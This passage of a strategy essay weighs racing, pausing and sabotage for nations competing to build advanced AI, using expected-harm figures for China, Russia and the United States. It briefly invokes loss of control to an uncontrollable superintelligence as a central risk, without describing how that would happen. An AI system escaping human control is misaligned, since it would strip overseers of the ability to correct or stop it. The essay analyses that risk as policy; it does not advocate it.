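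Pausing is usually easier to reverse than going ahead, because a country can restart its work after a pause but cannot undo the creation of an uncontrollable superintelligence. This favours caution when governments expect to learn more soon, and it fits Frelinger and Mueller's aim of keeping later leaders' options open. But if the rival began an intelligence explosion during the pause, the country that paused might never make up the lost months.

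### The choice for a state that is behind

A trailing state has less to gain from racing, because it will probably lose anyway. Suppose that China is some way behind, and that racing would cut the chance of an American victory by only 5 percentage points. If an American victory had a harm of 80 for China, on a scale where loss of control has a harm of 100, racing would avoid 4 units of harm. But if racing also raised the chance of loss of control by even 5 points, it would add 5 units of harm, so China would be better off not racing even before it considered the danger of an American attack.

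*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models competition between two states and includes a "safe loss", in which a state's rival wins but the state itself remains safe. This may be the best outcome a trailing state can realistically hope for. Whether an American victory would be safe matters much more to China than whether China can improve its small chance of winning.

If China thinks losing the race would not be safe, sabotage looks better than racing. Suppose sabotage would cut the chance of an American victory by 25 percentage points and raise the chance of war by 10. It would avoid 20 units of expected harm from an American victory and add 8 from war. So the rule that implies the United States should be careful about racing may also imply that China should sabotage an American race.

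The same reasoning would apply to the United States if China took the lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote in TIME that Washington might then rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. American officials who regard Chinese sabotage as unthinkable aggression could then consider sabotaging China's projects.

Russia has even less to gain from racing, since it has little chance of winning. Sabotage might not help it much either, because crippling the American project could let China win. If sabotage took 25 points from the United States and 15 of them went to China, and Russia feared both countries equally, Russia would avoid only 8 units of harm. That is no more than the harm it would face from the added danger of war.

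A trailing state's decision therefore depends heavily on how it expects the winner to behave. If the United States could credibly reduce the harm its victory would do to China from 80 to 30, the same Chinese sabotage would prevent only 7.5 units of harm and add 8, so it would no longer be worthwhile.
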